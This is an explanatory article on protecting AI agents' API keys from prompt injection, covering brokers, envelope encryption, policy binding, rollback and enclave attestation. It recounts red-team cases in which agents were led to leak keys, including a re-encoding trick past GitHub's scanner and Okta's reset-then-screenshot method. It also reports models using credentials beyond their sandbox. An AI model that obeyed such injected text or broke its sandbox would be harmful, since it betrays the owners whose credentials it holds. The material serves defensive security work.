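# Policy-bound secret release: protecting AI agents' credentials from prompt injection

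## Why an agent that holds a key can be tricked into giving it away

Policy-bound secret release protects the API keys, access tokens and signing keys that AI agents need for their work. It keeps each secret encrypted outside the agent and permits its use only under rules attached to that secret, such as which internet domains may receive it or how much money the agent may spend with it. The method addresses a weakness peculiar to agents, which is that text planted in the material an agent reads can steer what it does next. An attacker can use such text to trick an agent that holds a key into giving it away.

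Here, an agent is a language model that works through tools such as a shell, a browser or an API client, together with the software that runs it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026) describes agents as hybrids of conventional programs and AI models. A programmer fixes most of the steps of ordinary software in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it runs, based on whatever text is in its context, the running transcript that the model takes as input each time it produces an output. This transcript contains the user's request and every web page, email, file and command output that the agent has fetched since.

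Most of the secrets that agents use are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who has them. A service that receives an API key checks that the key is valid but cannot identify who sent it. The US standards agency NIST has warned about this property of static keys and long-lived tokens, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*. Attackers also sell stolen keys. Google's threat analysts found more than 23,800 secrets on one attacker's server, including keys for AI services, and saw the average advertised price of an AI account more than double during 2026.

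In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the standard example. An attacker sends an email with hidden text asking for the last month of internal messages. When the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. Kim and colleagues call this the indirect form because the attacker changes only outside material that the agent later retrieves. In the direct form, the malicious instructions are in the user's own input.

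### The path of a key

Developers usually give an agent a key as an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. By older standards this is good practice, because it keeps the key out of the source code. But a program normally passes its environment variables on to any program it launches, including the shell that the model operates, so any command the model runs can read the key.

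A single command that prints the program's settings, or opens the file that stores them, is enough to expose the key to the model. Developers routinely run such commands when debugging. The software around the model, usually called the harness, copies the output into the context, where the model can repeat, translate or encode the key like any other text. The model can then leak the key by including it in the arguments of one more tool call, such as a web request, a code commit or a comment on a public page.

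The security researcher Aonan Guan, working with researchers from Johns Hopkins University, extracted keys this way from three agents that run automated jobs on the code-hosting site GitHub. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that a malicious title on a proposed code change was enough to make one of them publish its keys as "findings" in a comment. GitHub's own Copilot agent had more protection. It removed sensitive variables from the shell's environment, scanned output for secrets and ran behind a network firewall. Guan got past all three defenses because the parent process still held the variables, a simple re-encoding hid them from the scanner, and the firewall had to allow the ordinary code upload that carried them out.

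Keys can also leak without an attacker. When a developer tells the coding agent Claude Code to stop asking before it runs a command, the program saves that exact command to a settings file, including any password in it. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of such files. In 539 of the 1,105 affected repositories, Claude had co-written the commit that changed the file.

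### What a secrets manager assumes

Companies already have secrets managers, which store keys encrypted, check which program is requesting a key, log the request and return the key. This keeps keys out of source code and makes a stolen disk much less useful. But the protection ends when the key is delivered, and the design then relies on the receiving program to use the key only as its programmers wrote. That is a fair assumption for a payroll system, which may have bugs but won't be persuaded by the wording of an invoice to email its database password to a supplier.

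An agent can pass every check the secrets manager makes, properly receive the key, and still be tricked into sending it to someone else by instructions in an invoice it reads later.

Norm Hardy described the underlying pattern in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler at a computer time-sharing company had permission to write into a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also tell the compiler where to put its debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler used its own. Hardy's remedy was to make the caller supply the permission along with the file name, so that the compiler would never apply its own authority to a name a user had picked. An agent is also a deputy, since it holds its owner's authority and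 takes in other people's words. But the remedy works poorly for agents, because nothing in a context ties a sentence to the authority of the person who wrote it, and any sentence can cause the confusion, whereas in Hardy's compiler only the output file name could.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out the even older principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should run with only the powers the job requires. This limits the damage a confused deputy can do. In practice, however, the company issuing a key decides how finely its powers can be divided, and many keys grant a fixed set of powers.

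### Leaks in practice

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a controlled internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher phished a colleague into launching Claude Code with a malicious prompt. The email looked like everyday collaboration, and the prompt, ready to paste, read like routine setup work. Its steps included reading the file that held the employee's Amazon cloud credentials, encoding the contents and sending them to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs.

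That figure comes from one prompt, delivered through a deceived user, so it is weak evidence of how often Claude obeys text hidden in a web page. Anthropic's defences in the model check for departures from what the user wants, and here the user had typed the request. The company thinks a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. Anthropic concluded that the theft would have been stopped by a block on the outgoing request or a boundary that kept the credentials file out of reach. When staff later shared the working prompt on the company's Slack, someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so a prompt that had worked as a direct injection could now reach them as an indirect one.

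The theft at METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, took even less skill. In March 2026 one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud server behind a login page. The app, largely AI-written, had a flaw that silently switched the login off, and for several days anyone on the internet could reach it. An attacker found the dashboard and asked an agent for its model provider's API key. Over about three weeks the attacker used up credits worth roughly $600,000, which the provider had given METR for free. METR's staff were used to heavy usage and spurious errors, and they received no bill that might have alerted them. They could not have capped the loss beforehand, because the provider offered no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key. The attacker also installed a login key for lasting access to the server, and someone who can do that can probably find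 an API key without asking an agent for it. A more guarded model might therefore have made little difference, but keeping the key off the server would have helped a great deal.

Models sometimes refuse to reveal a credential, but a persistent attacker can overcome the refusal. The identity company Okta tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with full access to a computer. In one scenario, described in IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws*, the attacker had taken over the Telegram account that commanded the agent. The testers persuaded the agent that its user understood the risks, then had it display an access token in a terminal window, which they could not see from Telegram. They then reset the agent, which erased its memory of displaying the token, and asked it for a screenshot.

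The security firm Novee looked for gaps between the checks that harnesses use to catch such attacks. It tested coding agents in build pipelines, the automated jobs that test and publish code and hold keys to do so. Novee's engineer Elad Meged attacked the agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the vendors' own repositories and default configurations. A single untrusted bug report on GitHub could start the attack (Underhill, 2026, *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*). In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Meged calls prompt injection "just the delivery mechanism". The secret leaked because the harness made two decisions that were each defensible alone. It approved a command because the command only read data, and it published the output because publishing was the default.

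Anthropic patched each hole and paid for each report, but Meged kept finding others. By the last round he was recovering secrets with no connection to an attacker's server, no writes and no log entries. In Google's Gemini CLI, the harness failed to enforce an operator-configured restriction at execution time. Google's advisory gives the flaw a severity score of 10.0, the maximum. In OpenAI's Codex, a later stage of a job trusted files that an earlier stage had written. Most of this account comes from the finder, though the bounties and the advisory support much of it. It suggests that adding checks to a harness that still holds the key only delays a leak.

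### How well models resist

Developers have made models much harder to inject, and attacks on the best models now rarely succeed. In May 2026, Anthropic reported a success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 of about 0.1% for a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to what failed before. In September, it published results for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1,804 attacks that the security company Gray Swan had selected from public competitions. The chance that at least one attack succeeds was 0.1% for one attempt, 0.7% for ten and 1.0% for fifteen. For the best model from any other developer, the chance was 9.2% for fifteen attempts.

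Those attacks were a fixed set. Attackers who optimise against the test do far better in some settings, as the other results for Fable 5.1 show. The added safeguards in the right-hand column are detectors that inspect tool outputs before the model acts on them. The browser test also uses a second filter on the agent's actions.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|
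| Coding, adaptive attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger adaptive attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Operating a desktop, adaptive attacker | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browser, attacks first developed against an older model | 2.64% | 0% |

Every successful attack behind the 56.87% came from Opus 4.8, an older model to which Fable 5.1 passes requests that resemble hacking. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable answered itself led to a successful attack. The test also favored the attacker, which had trained on the same 40 scenarios and had 200 tries at each, a setup Anthropic calls highly permissive. Still, users get the product with the fallback included, and with the safeguards on, the attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

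Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, and Gray Swan has begun to publish its own comparison across developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the rate at which models were compromised within 15 attacks ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Anyone designing protection for keys has to account for the whole range, because the key's owner may run any of these models.

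Even a good model can be tricked if an attacker tries often enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.1%, that is about 9.5% for 100 attempts and 63% for 1,000. Real attempts are not independent, because some situations are easy to exploit and others almost impossible, and the 5–6% measured for Opus 4.7 is below the formula's 9.5%. But an attacker who sends one email to each of a thousand inboxes can expect about one success at that rate whether or not the attempts are independent, and the other 999 emails cost almost nothing.

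An attacker needs to trick an agent into revealing a bearer credential only once. The attacker can then do everything the key allows until somebody revokes it, whereas tricking the agent into deleting a file causes only the loss of that file. Revocation may take a while because, as Anthropic notes, the log contains only an authorised API call that worked after a successful injection.

### The attacker assumed from here on

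Kim and colleagues classify attackers by what they can reach: outside material that the agent will read, the user's input, or the agent's own components. The designs in the following sections must withstand an attacker who controls what the agent reads. The stricter ones must withstand an attacker who also controls everything the agent does, including every tool call and its arguments.

The cases above come close to the stricter assumption. METR's attacker gave the agent orders directly, and Novee's attacks turned the harness's own approvals against it. The assumption also covers agents that overstep when nobody is attacking. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of them solvable only by breaking out. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026),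 Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The trend is encouraging, but 3.1% is still too high to trust a model with a signing key.

The attacker does not control the broker, the trusted program that holds the secrets, checks the policy and makes or completes requests for the agent. The agent sees at most a placeholder, a harmless stand-in value. The attacker can send the broker any request the agent could send, with any stated reason, as often as the broker will answer, but cannot read the broker's memory or change its code or rules. The broker must therefore ignore the reasons the agent gives and decide based on facts it can check itself, such as the destination of a request or the sum involved. The attacker may still do harm through requests that the rules allow, without stealing a key.

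## How a secret is encrypted and tied to its policy

Between requests, the broker keeps its secrets in a database on disk. Encryption protects them from someone who copies the database. The policy also needs protection from someone who can edit the database, since an intruder could otherwise rewrite its rules to remove the restrictions. This takes more work than encrypting the secrets.

### Keys that encrypt keys

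The usual method is envelope encryption. The broker generates a random data key for each secret and encrypts the secret with it. It then encrypts, or "wraps", the data key with a master key and stores the wrapped data key beside the encrypted secret. The master key stays elsewhere, such as in the operating system's keychain or in a hardware security module (HSM), a device that uses keys on request and guards them against copying. To read a secret, the broker unwraps its data key and decrypts only that secret.

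Two layers make keys easy to change. When the master key changes, the broker rewraps the data keys, which are 32 bytes each, without re-encrypting the secrets. It can also wrap the same key several times so several people or devices can open the store. svault-ai, a vault for agents' secrets, uses one data key per project and adds a third layer by wrapping the master key under a passphrase. It can wrap further copies under a hardware security key or a recovery code, and any one of these opens the store.

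IronClaw, an open-source agent runtime, derives each secret's key instead of wrapping it. It feeds the master key and a random 32-byte salt into HKDF, a standard key-derivation function, and stores the salt beside the encrypted value. This is simpler because there are no wrapped keys to store, but changing the master key changes every derived key, so the broker must re-encrypt every secret. IronClaw's documentation lists key rotation without re-encrypting everything as a benefit, but that applies only to changing one secret's salt.

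Both systems encrypt with AES-256-GCM. AES-256 is a standard cipher with a 256-bit key, and GCM is a way of using it that also detects tampering. Encryption takes the key, the secret and a nonce (a number that must never repeat under the same key) and produces the ciphertext and a 16-byte tag. At decryption, the program recomputes the tag and returns an error if it differs from the one supplied with the ciphertext. Changing even one bit of the ciphertext causes this error, and an attacker without the key cannot compute a valid tag for the altered version.

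How well encryption protects stored secrets from theft depends largely on where the master key is kept. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) sets out security properties for systems that let agents use secrets, and it does not count a store as protected against theft if the thief finds the unlocking key in the same place. IronClaw accepts a master key from either the keychain or an environment variable. If an administrator sets that variable in a file on the same disk as the database, a thief who copies the disk gets both the encrypted secrets and the key.

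### Binding the policy to the ciphertext

GCM accepts one more input, called associated data, which it authenticates without encrypting. The broker can use it to attach a policy to a secret:

(*c*, *t*) = Enc(*k*, *n*, *s*; *a*), with *a* = id ‖ version ‖ H(policy)

Here *k* is the data key, *n* the nonce, *s* the secret, *c* the ciphertext and *t* the tag. H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into a 32-byte fingerprint, and ‖ joins strings end to end. The policy stays readable in the database so the broker can check a request against it before decrypting. To decrypt the secret, the broker hashes the policy it has just read and includes the hash in *a*. If somebody has added their own server to the permitted domains, the hash is different, the tag check fails, and the broker gets an error instead of the secret.

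The identifier in *a* stops an attacker from moving ciphertexts between rows. Without it, an attacker could copy the encrypted payment key into the row of a secret with a weaker policy and have the broker use the key under that policy.

Yu and colleagues use the same technique when their broker seals a secret for delivery to a named recipient. The broker uses the hash of the authorised operation as the associated data, so nobody can present the sealed package as part of a different operation. They also warn that hashing a structured text is safe only if it has exactly one encoding. If two different policies can produce the same bytes, an attacker can swap one for the other without breaking the hash function.

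The alternative is to put the policy inside the ciphertext with the secret, as svault-ai does. This authenticates the policy just as well and hides it, so an agent cannot study the rules to plan a way around them. But the broker must decrypt the ciphertext before it can check whether the request is allowed.

Neither method ensures that the broker enforces the policy. The broker's code still has to check each request against the rules, and anyone who holds the data key can re-encrypt the secret under different rules.

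In a simpler design, the broker encrypts the secret but reads the policy from an ordinary database row. Scarab Project's *Secrets Overview* describes an agent system that encrypts secret values with AES-256-GCM and keeps its approval policies, each naming a secret, a tool and a host, in a separate SQLite policy store. If nothing authenticates those rows, an attacker who can write to the database can add a policy that names their own server, then plant text that leads the agent to send a request there. The broker finds the matching policy, decrypts the secret and sends it to the attacker, who never has to break the encryption.

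IronClaw is exposed in a similar way, going by its documentation. It stores a secret's expiry date in the same row as the ciphertext, and host patterns and lists of permitted secrets in each tool's configuration. The documented encryption call takes only the secret, with no associated data. If the code matches the documentation, an attacker with write access could postpone an expiry date, or swap two secrets by exchanging the encrypted values and salts in their rows.

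| How the broker stores secrets | What a stolen copy reveals | What write access adds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain values, policy in rows | Every secret | Rewriting any rule |
| Encrypted values, policy in unauthenticated rows | Ciphertext and rules | Rewriting a rule, then having the agent request the secret |
| Encrypted values, policy hash as associated data | Ciphertext and rules | Restoring an old policy with its old ciphertext, deleting secrets |
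| The same, with a version counter the attacker cannot reach | Ciphertext and rules | Deleting or corrupting secrets |

The table assumes that the attacker does not have the master key.

### Restoring an old policy

Suppose version 4 of a policy allowed two domains. The owner then removed one, and the broker re-encrypted the secret under version 5. An attacker with write access and a backup from before the change restores the whole version 4 row, including both policy and ciphertext. The hash matches the policy and the tag is valid, so the removed domain works again. The tag shows that the row is genuine but doesn't show whether it is current. *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019) describes the general form of this rollback attack, in which an untrusted host swaps in older data that still authenticates.

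A program cannot detect this from its own disk. *Rollbaccine* (2025) explains that the attacker can crash the program, which clears its memory, then restore the disk before the program restarts, so the attack looks like an ordinary crash. The paper gives the example of a counter on disk that limits password guesses. An attacker who keeps restoring the disk to a point before the counter went up gets unlimited guesses. A daily quota on reading a secret has the same weakness if the broker keeps the count on a disk that the attacker can restore.

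The version number in the associated data therefore helps only if the broker can compare it with a number that the attacker cannot decrease. A trusted monotonic counter, a piece of protected hardware that can only count upwards, can provide such a number. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) describes how a program increments the counter whenever it saves its state, and stores the new value with the state. On restart, the program refuses any state whose value is out of date.

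The method has practical drawbacks. A crash between incrementing the counter and finishing the save looks exactly like an attack. The counter normally belongs to one machine, so moving the broker to another requires a migration procedure and a trusted party. Hardware counters are also slow. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020), which presents an enclave-based service for managing secrets and policies, measured 13 increments per second. That is fast enough for policy changes, which are rare, but too slow to count every use of a frequently used key.

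A remote server can hold the number instead, as in *Fidelius* (2018), a design for protecting secrets from a compromised browser. The server sends its revision number to the user's machine at the start of each session. A mismatch with the number in the local data reveals a rollback or a deletion.

An owner without a counter can still get most of its protection by replacing the key at the issuing service whenever the policy gets stricter. The key in any restored ciphertext then no longer works. Yu and colleagues require something similar of anyone who adopts their protocol, because encrypting an unchanged API key under new encryption keys doesn't protect against a copy that someone took earlier.

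### Signed grants

Lit Protocol, a company that runs a service for using keys inside enclaves, combines these parts in its Keychain. An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a hardware-isolated environment whose memory the host's other software cannot read. According to Lit Protocol, the Keychain's first design encrypts a secret with AES-256-GCM under a key that the enclave derives internally and never exports. Lit's database holds only the ciphertext, version numbers and policy.

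Lit Protocol's *Lit Agent Keychain* describes how an agent reads the secret in two calls. The agent first asks Lit's ordinary server for access, using its own key. The server checks that the agent is on the secret's list, that it has reads left that day, and that the policy has not expired. If these release conditions are met, the server signs a grant valid for about two minutes and returns it with the ciphertext and the code of a small reader program. In the second call, the agent sends all three to the enclave, where the reader program verifies the grant, decrypts the secret and returns it to the agent.

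The enclave identifies a program by its content hash, so changing one character produces a different hash. In Lit Protocol's example, changing a program to approve payments up to 1,001 instead of 1,000 flips about half the bits of its hash. Smart contracts (programs on a blockchain, here Base) list which program hashes may use which keys. The enclave hashes the code it receives, reads the list and refuses any code whose hash isn't on it, so an attacker cannot get the secret out by submitting a reader program with the grant check removed.

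This first design binds the ciphertext to a program, but the agent list and the daily quota are still database rows that Lit's server reads before it signs a grant. A thief with a copy of the database gets nothing readable. But someone who could edit those rows, or who stole the server's signing key, could obtain valid grants for an agent the owner never approved. The two-minute limit makes a stolen grant less useful, but it doesn't prevent an attacker from obtaining fraudulent grants in this way.

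Version 2.2.3 of Lit Protocol's *Lit Agent Keychain*, a later version, removes that power from the server. The owner signs each approval and the enclave checks the signature, so the operator cannot invent permissions. Each approval names the agent's public key and the version of the secret, and expires after 30 days by default. Lit Protocol states that rollback is still possible, because the operator can undo a revocation by replaying an older approval that has not yet expired. At the default setting, an owner who revokes an agent the day after approving it could be exposed for up to another 29 days.

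Lit's wider platform offers a stronger answer by keeping the policy in smart contracts. According to Lit Protocol, the enclave reads the contracts on every request, and only an owner can change them. Nobody can roll back a public blockchain by restoring an old backup, but the enclave may still apply outdated rules if the chain data it receives is out of date.

Yu and colleagues go further and make the grant carry the decryption key. Their broker cannot open the store by itself, because the wrapping key comes from a passkey on the user's device. The agent proposes an operation *o*, and the broker issues a random single-use token *r*. The device shows the operation to the user, who approves it, and then signs

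β = H(label ‖ *r* ‖ H(*o*))

where the label is a fixed text that keeps this signature from being valid anywhere else. The device sends the broker the operation, the signature and the wrapping key over an encrypted channel. The broker uses up *r*, recomputes β from the operation it received and checks the signature. Only then does it unwrap the store and carry out the operation. Altering the operation after approval changes β and invalidates the signature, and replaying the grant fails because *r* is gone.

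In the paper's test, the procedure added 0.76 milliseconds to a call, using a software stand-in for the passkey and excluding the time the user takes to decide. That decision time is the main burden, so the protocol also allows standing grants that cover repeated low-risk operations until they expire. Under such a grant, a deceived agent can again carry out those operations without anyone reviewing them.

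### What attestation proves

A client that sends a secret to an enclave relies on attestation to distinguish the enclave from an ordinary server running a modified program. Before the enclave starts, the processor hashes the enclave's code. It then signs a report containing that hash with a key that only genuine hardware should hold. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes how the chip's manufacturer certifies the signing key and the verifier follows the certificates back to the manufacturer. The verifier also compares the hash with that of the code it expects.

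The client must also check that its connection ends inside the same enclave. Lit's enclave generates its own private key for encrypted web connections, and Lit Protocol binds the matching certificate to the report, so a server in the middle cannot pass off somebody else's report as its own.

A valid report shows that genuine hardware, at a stated firmware version, started a particular piece of code. As Lit acknowledges, it doesn't show that the code is free of bugs. An ordinary report also doesn't show which organisation physically controls the machine, a gap that Sakurai's paper tries to fill.

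Microsoft's Azure cloud uses attestation as a release condition. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* describes keys that an HSM protects and releases only to an attested enclave, under a policy that the owner sets when creating the key. According to a Microsoft walk-through, the enclave presents a signed token listing claims about itself, and the key service compares those claims with the policy. The account making the request also needs permission to release keys. The token includes a public key whose private half belongs to the enclave. According to Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar*, the service uses this public key to encrypt the key it releases, so anyone who intercepts the released key gets only ciphertext.

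The choice of claim determines which programs can obtain the key. One policy in Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* releases a key to any enclave whose signer's hash equals a given value. A developer can then update the program without changing the policy, but an old version with a known bug can also get the key unless the policy sets a minimum version. Lit's content hashes admit one exact program, so each update needs a new approval. Azure also lets an owner mark a release policy as immutable, according to *KeyReleasePolicy interface*. An immutable policy has no older versions to restore, but the owner can never tighten it.

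Azure's policy restricts which environments can receive the key, but not what a program does with the key once it is there. IronClaw's documentation describes no hardware check before decryption, but the runtime decrypts a secret only for a request whose destination matches that secret's configured hosts. This constraint on use is more relevant to defending against prompt injection than Azure's constraint on the environment.

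### Attacks on enclaves

Since September 2025, researchers have published several cheap attacks on the server chips that these services depend on. The attacks exploit a weakness in the chips' memory encryption. Sakurai explains that while the key is unchanged, the same data at the same physical address produces the same ciphertext. Someone who can watch the traffic between processor and memory can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them.

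Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, did this with an interposer, a circuit placed between the memory module and its slot, which they built from second-hand parts for under $1,000. To sign a report, Intel's software fills a table with precomputed values, then looks up entries according to the bits of a secret number that it picks afresh for each signature. The researchers recorded the ciphertext of each entry and watched which entries the processor fetched, which let them recover the secret number. The long-term signing key can be calculated from that number and the finished signature, so a single signing operation was enough. The machines were fully up to date and passed attestation. With the stolen key, the team could sign reports for any code, including code running outside any enclave.

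The attack became public on 28 October 2025. WireTap, a related attack on an older generation of memory, had appeared four weeks earlier and took under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Another attack, Battering RAM from KU Leuven, used a module costing less than 50 euros. Intel and AMD both say their products are not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind, and AMD plans no mitigation (Intel, *TEE.fail*, 2025; AMD, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Better memory encryption would require new hardware, so Chuang and colleagues expect the method to keep working for the foreseeable future.

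*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, May 2026) describes a later attack that needs no physical access. It targets Milan, the first generation of AMD server chips with the SEV-SNP enclave technology. AMD designed these chips to resist firmware rollback, the same problem that affects stored policies. Each chip contains a secret root seed and hashes it repeatedly to compute a chain of further seeds, *S*ᵢ₋₁ = H(*S*ᵢ). Firmware of version *v* receives a signing key based on *S*ᵥ. It can compute older versions' keys by hashing further, but it cannot reverse the hash to compute newer ones, so a broken old version should not be able to impersonate its replacement.

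Shen and Qin extracted the root seed at the top of the chain. They loaded their own firmware through a flaw that AMD had briefly disclosed in 2021, then found that AMD had protected the chip's sensitive fuses against reading but not properly against writing. The seed let them forge reports for any firmware version. The attack requires full control of the host and the ability to rewrite its firmware storage. A dishonest operator has both, and a remote intruder might gain them. They demonstrated the attack only on Milan.

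These results matter for Lit because Chuang and colleagues broke the guarantees of applications that rely on dstack, the software layer on which Lit's enclaves run. Lit is moving from Intel's technology to AMD's, and Lit Protocol will retire its Intel address, which version 2.2.3 of the Keychain still uses by default, on 31 December 2026. The move doesn't end the exposure to physical attacks, because Chuang and colleagues also extracted signing keys from inside an AMD enclave on a much newer chip than Milan. The worst case for Lit would be a forged report with a valid signature and an approved release hash, because Lit's key service gives keys to a machine that presents such a report.

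The practical defence is to check who holds the machine. In Sakurai's proposal, an organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it owns, and the verifier compares that identifier with the one in the report. An attacker who steals a signing key from their own machine at home can then forge reports only for a machine the organisation hasn't certified. The check adds about 5 milliseconds. It assumes that the organisation guards its machines, and it gives no protection if the operator of a certified Milan machine runs Shen and Qin's attack on it. Users of an enclave service need to trust its operator less than they otherwise would, but they still have to trust whoever holds the hardware.

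### A deceived agent with permission to ask

An attacker who controls only the text that an approved agent reads does not need to tamper with hardware or forge attestation reports. The agent can obtain the secret properly and then leak it, as it can with an ordinary secrets manager. In the Keychain's default mode, the agent receives the plain value, and Lit warns that one of its tools puts that value directly into the model's context. A daily quota gives little protection because one read is enough, and revoking the agent afterwards does not undo that read. Lit also offers a mode in which the value never leaves the enclave.

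Yu and colleagues therefore treat theft of the store and compromise of the agent as separate tests. In their ratings, IronClaw passes both because it encrypts its database and keeps the unencrypted secret away from the agent's tools. They rate a standard pattern for giving agents credentials from HashiCorp Vault, a widely used secrets manager, as partly protecting the store but not withstanding a compromised agent. The researchers have a rival design and based their ratings on public documentation, but the distinction between the two tests holds whatever the ratings.

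Unlike an encrypted store that hands out plain values, OpenClaw kept secrets unencrypted in a SQLite file as of September 2026, but its optional proxy gives the agent's commands only placeholders and inserts the real value only for hosts bound to that secret. The proxy can stop a deceived agent from sending a key to an attacker's server, but anyone who copies the file gets every key in it. File permissions restrict the database to the account that owns it. If the agent's shell runs under that account, an injected command could bypass the proxy and read the file. Even a broker with good host binding therefore benefits from encryption, provided the master key is kept where the shell cannot reach it.

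## Three ways to let an agent use a secret

Encryption protects a secret until the broker decrypts it. After that, what the policy can do depends on where the decrypted value goes. Suppose an agent needs a GitHub token to propose a code change. The broker can give the agent the token and let it call GitHub itself (plaintext access). The agent can instead write the request without the token, and a proxy can add the token as the request leaves (proxy insertion). Or the agent can ask only for a code change with a certain title, and the broker can make the call (broker execution). For a signing key, broker execution means that the broker signs and returns only the signature.

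| Mode | Where the real secret goes | What an attacker who controls the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintext access | To the agent, or to a command it runs | Copy the secret and use it from anywhere |
| Proxy insertion | From the proxy to the service | Send any request the proxy accepts |
| Broker execution | From the broker to the service, or nowhere if the broker only signs | Ask for any action the broker permits |

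### Rules that fail once the agent has the key

Release conditions are the rules a broker checks before it decrypts a secret, such as who may request it, when and how often. They work in every mode because the agent always needs the broker to decrypt a secret.

Use constraints limit what happens with the secret. To enforce a rule that a token may go only to GitHub, some program has to inspect every request that carries the token and block those addressed elsewhere. The broker can do this while it holds the only copy. Once the agent has a copy, the agent and anyone who obtains the token from it can send requests that bypass the broker. The broker therefore can't enforce a list of permitted domains for a secret it has handed out in plaintext.

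Release conditions are also somewhat weaker under plaintext access. A proxy can enforce a quota of ten requests a day by counting them. If the broker instead hands over the secret itself, as Lit's Keychain does by default, the quota only limits the agent to ten releases a day, and it can make any number of requests after each one.

The issuing service can still limit a key after it has left the broker, because that service receives every request made with it. *The end of credential sprawl for agents* (Zandi, Sabic and Voytenko, 2026) describes a product from the hosting company Vercel that relies on this. A program requests a short-lived token when it needs one, and GitHub, for example, can limit that token to reading a single repository. But the owner can use only the limits that the service offers, and these vary widely. METR's model provider, for instance, offered no spending limit on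 the kind of key that METR lost.

### When only the command receives the key

Many agents still have plaintext access to secrets. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) audited nine agents at a healthcare technology company and found 12 API keys in one agent's shell start-up file. Every account on another agent's machine could read that agent's credentials file.

Some agent software gives the key to the commands an agent runs but tries to keep it out of the model's context. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenHands, an open-source framework for coding agents, does this. When the model writes a shell command, OpenHands scans it for the names of registered secrets, exports the matching values as environment variables and runs the command. Before the model reads the output, OpenHands replaces any occurrence of those values with a fixed mask.

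Masking prevents accidental leaks, such as a debugging command that prints a key into the context. It is weak against an attacker because the command has the real value. An injected command can send the key to an outside server and print nothing. It can also encode the key before printing it, as Aonan Guan did to get past GitHub's scanner, so that OpenHands doesn't recognize the key and mask it. OpenHands releases a secret only to commands that name it, but a model under an attacker's control can write a command that includes the name.

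OpenHands can also pause for the user's approval when a tool call looks risky. Its built-in analyser has the model rate the risk of each of its own calls, and those ratings are unreliable if an attacker has steered the model.

### How a proxy inserts the secret

Proxy insertion keeps the value away from the commands as well. Anthropic, Docker, Cloudflare and the secrets-management company Infisical offer versions of it, and OpenAI uses it for code that runs in its hosted sandboxes. The versions differ in detail but follow similar steps.

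The program that launches the agent sets an environment variable such as GITHUB_TOKEN to a placeholder. Docker's *Credentials*, the documentation for its agent sandboxes, uses the text `proxy-managed`. The placeholder is needed because many client programs won't start without a key, and Infisical reports that agents often won't attempt a request without one that looks real.

The launcher also points the agent's programs at the proxy, usually through another environment variable, HTTPS_PROXY, which most web clients use. A command can ignore that variable and connect to the internet directly. The key is still safe because the command has only the placeholder, but the connection bypasses any traffic allowlist in the proxy. Docker prevents this by running the agent in a virtual machine whose web traffic can leave only through a proxy on the host. Infisical's customers have to sandbox the agent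 separately.

The proxy then has to decrypt the request. HTTPS normally encrypts a request all the way from the client to the website, so a program in between can read the host name but not the headers or body. The proxy therefore impersonates GitHub by presenting a certificate it made for GitHub's address. The client accepts this certificate because the launcher configured the client to trust the local certificate authority that signed it. The proxy can now read the request, and it opens a second encrypted connection to the real GitHub.

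Anyone with the certificate authority's private key could pose as any website to the agents that trust it. Infisical therefore keeps the root key on its own server. Each proxy gets an intermediate certificate valid for seven days, which it uses to issue 24-hour certificates for the hosts its agents contact. Cloudflare (2026) keeps the private key in a helper process and creates a separate authority for every sandbox, so a stolen key would work against only one sandbox.

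Before inserting a secret, Infisical's proxy identifies the agent by a short-lived token sent with each request, and it rejects requests without a valid one. It then checks the policy to see whether the destination matches a service that this agent may use. An attacker can trick the agent into leaking its token, as with any bearer credential. The attacker can't read secrets with the token but can make authenticated calls through the proxy if they can reach it. For this reason, Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* advises customers to keep the proxy on a private network.

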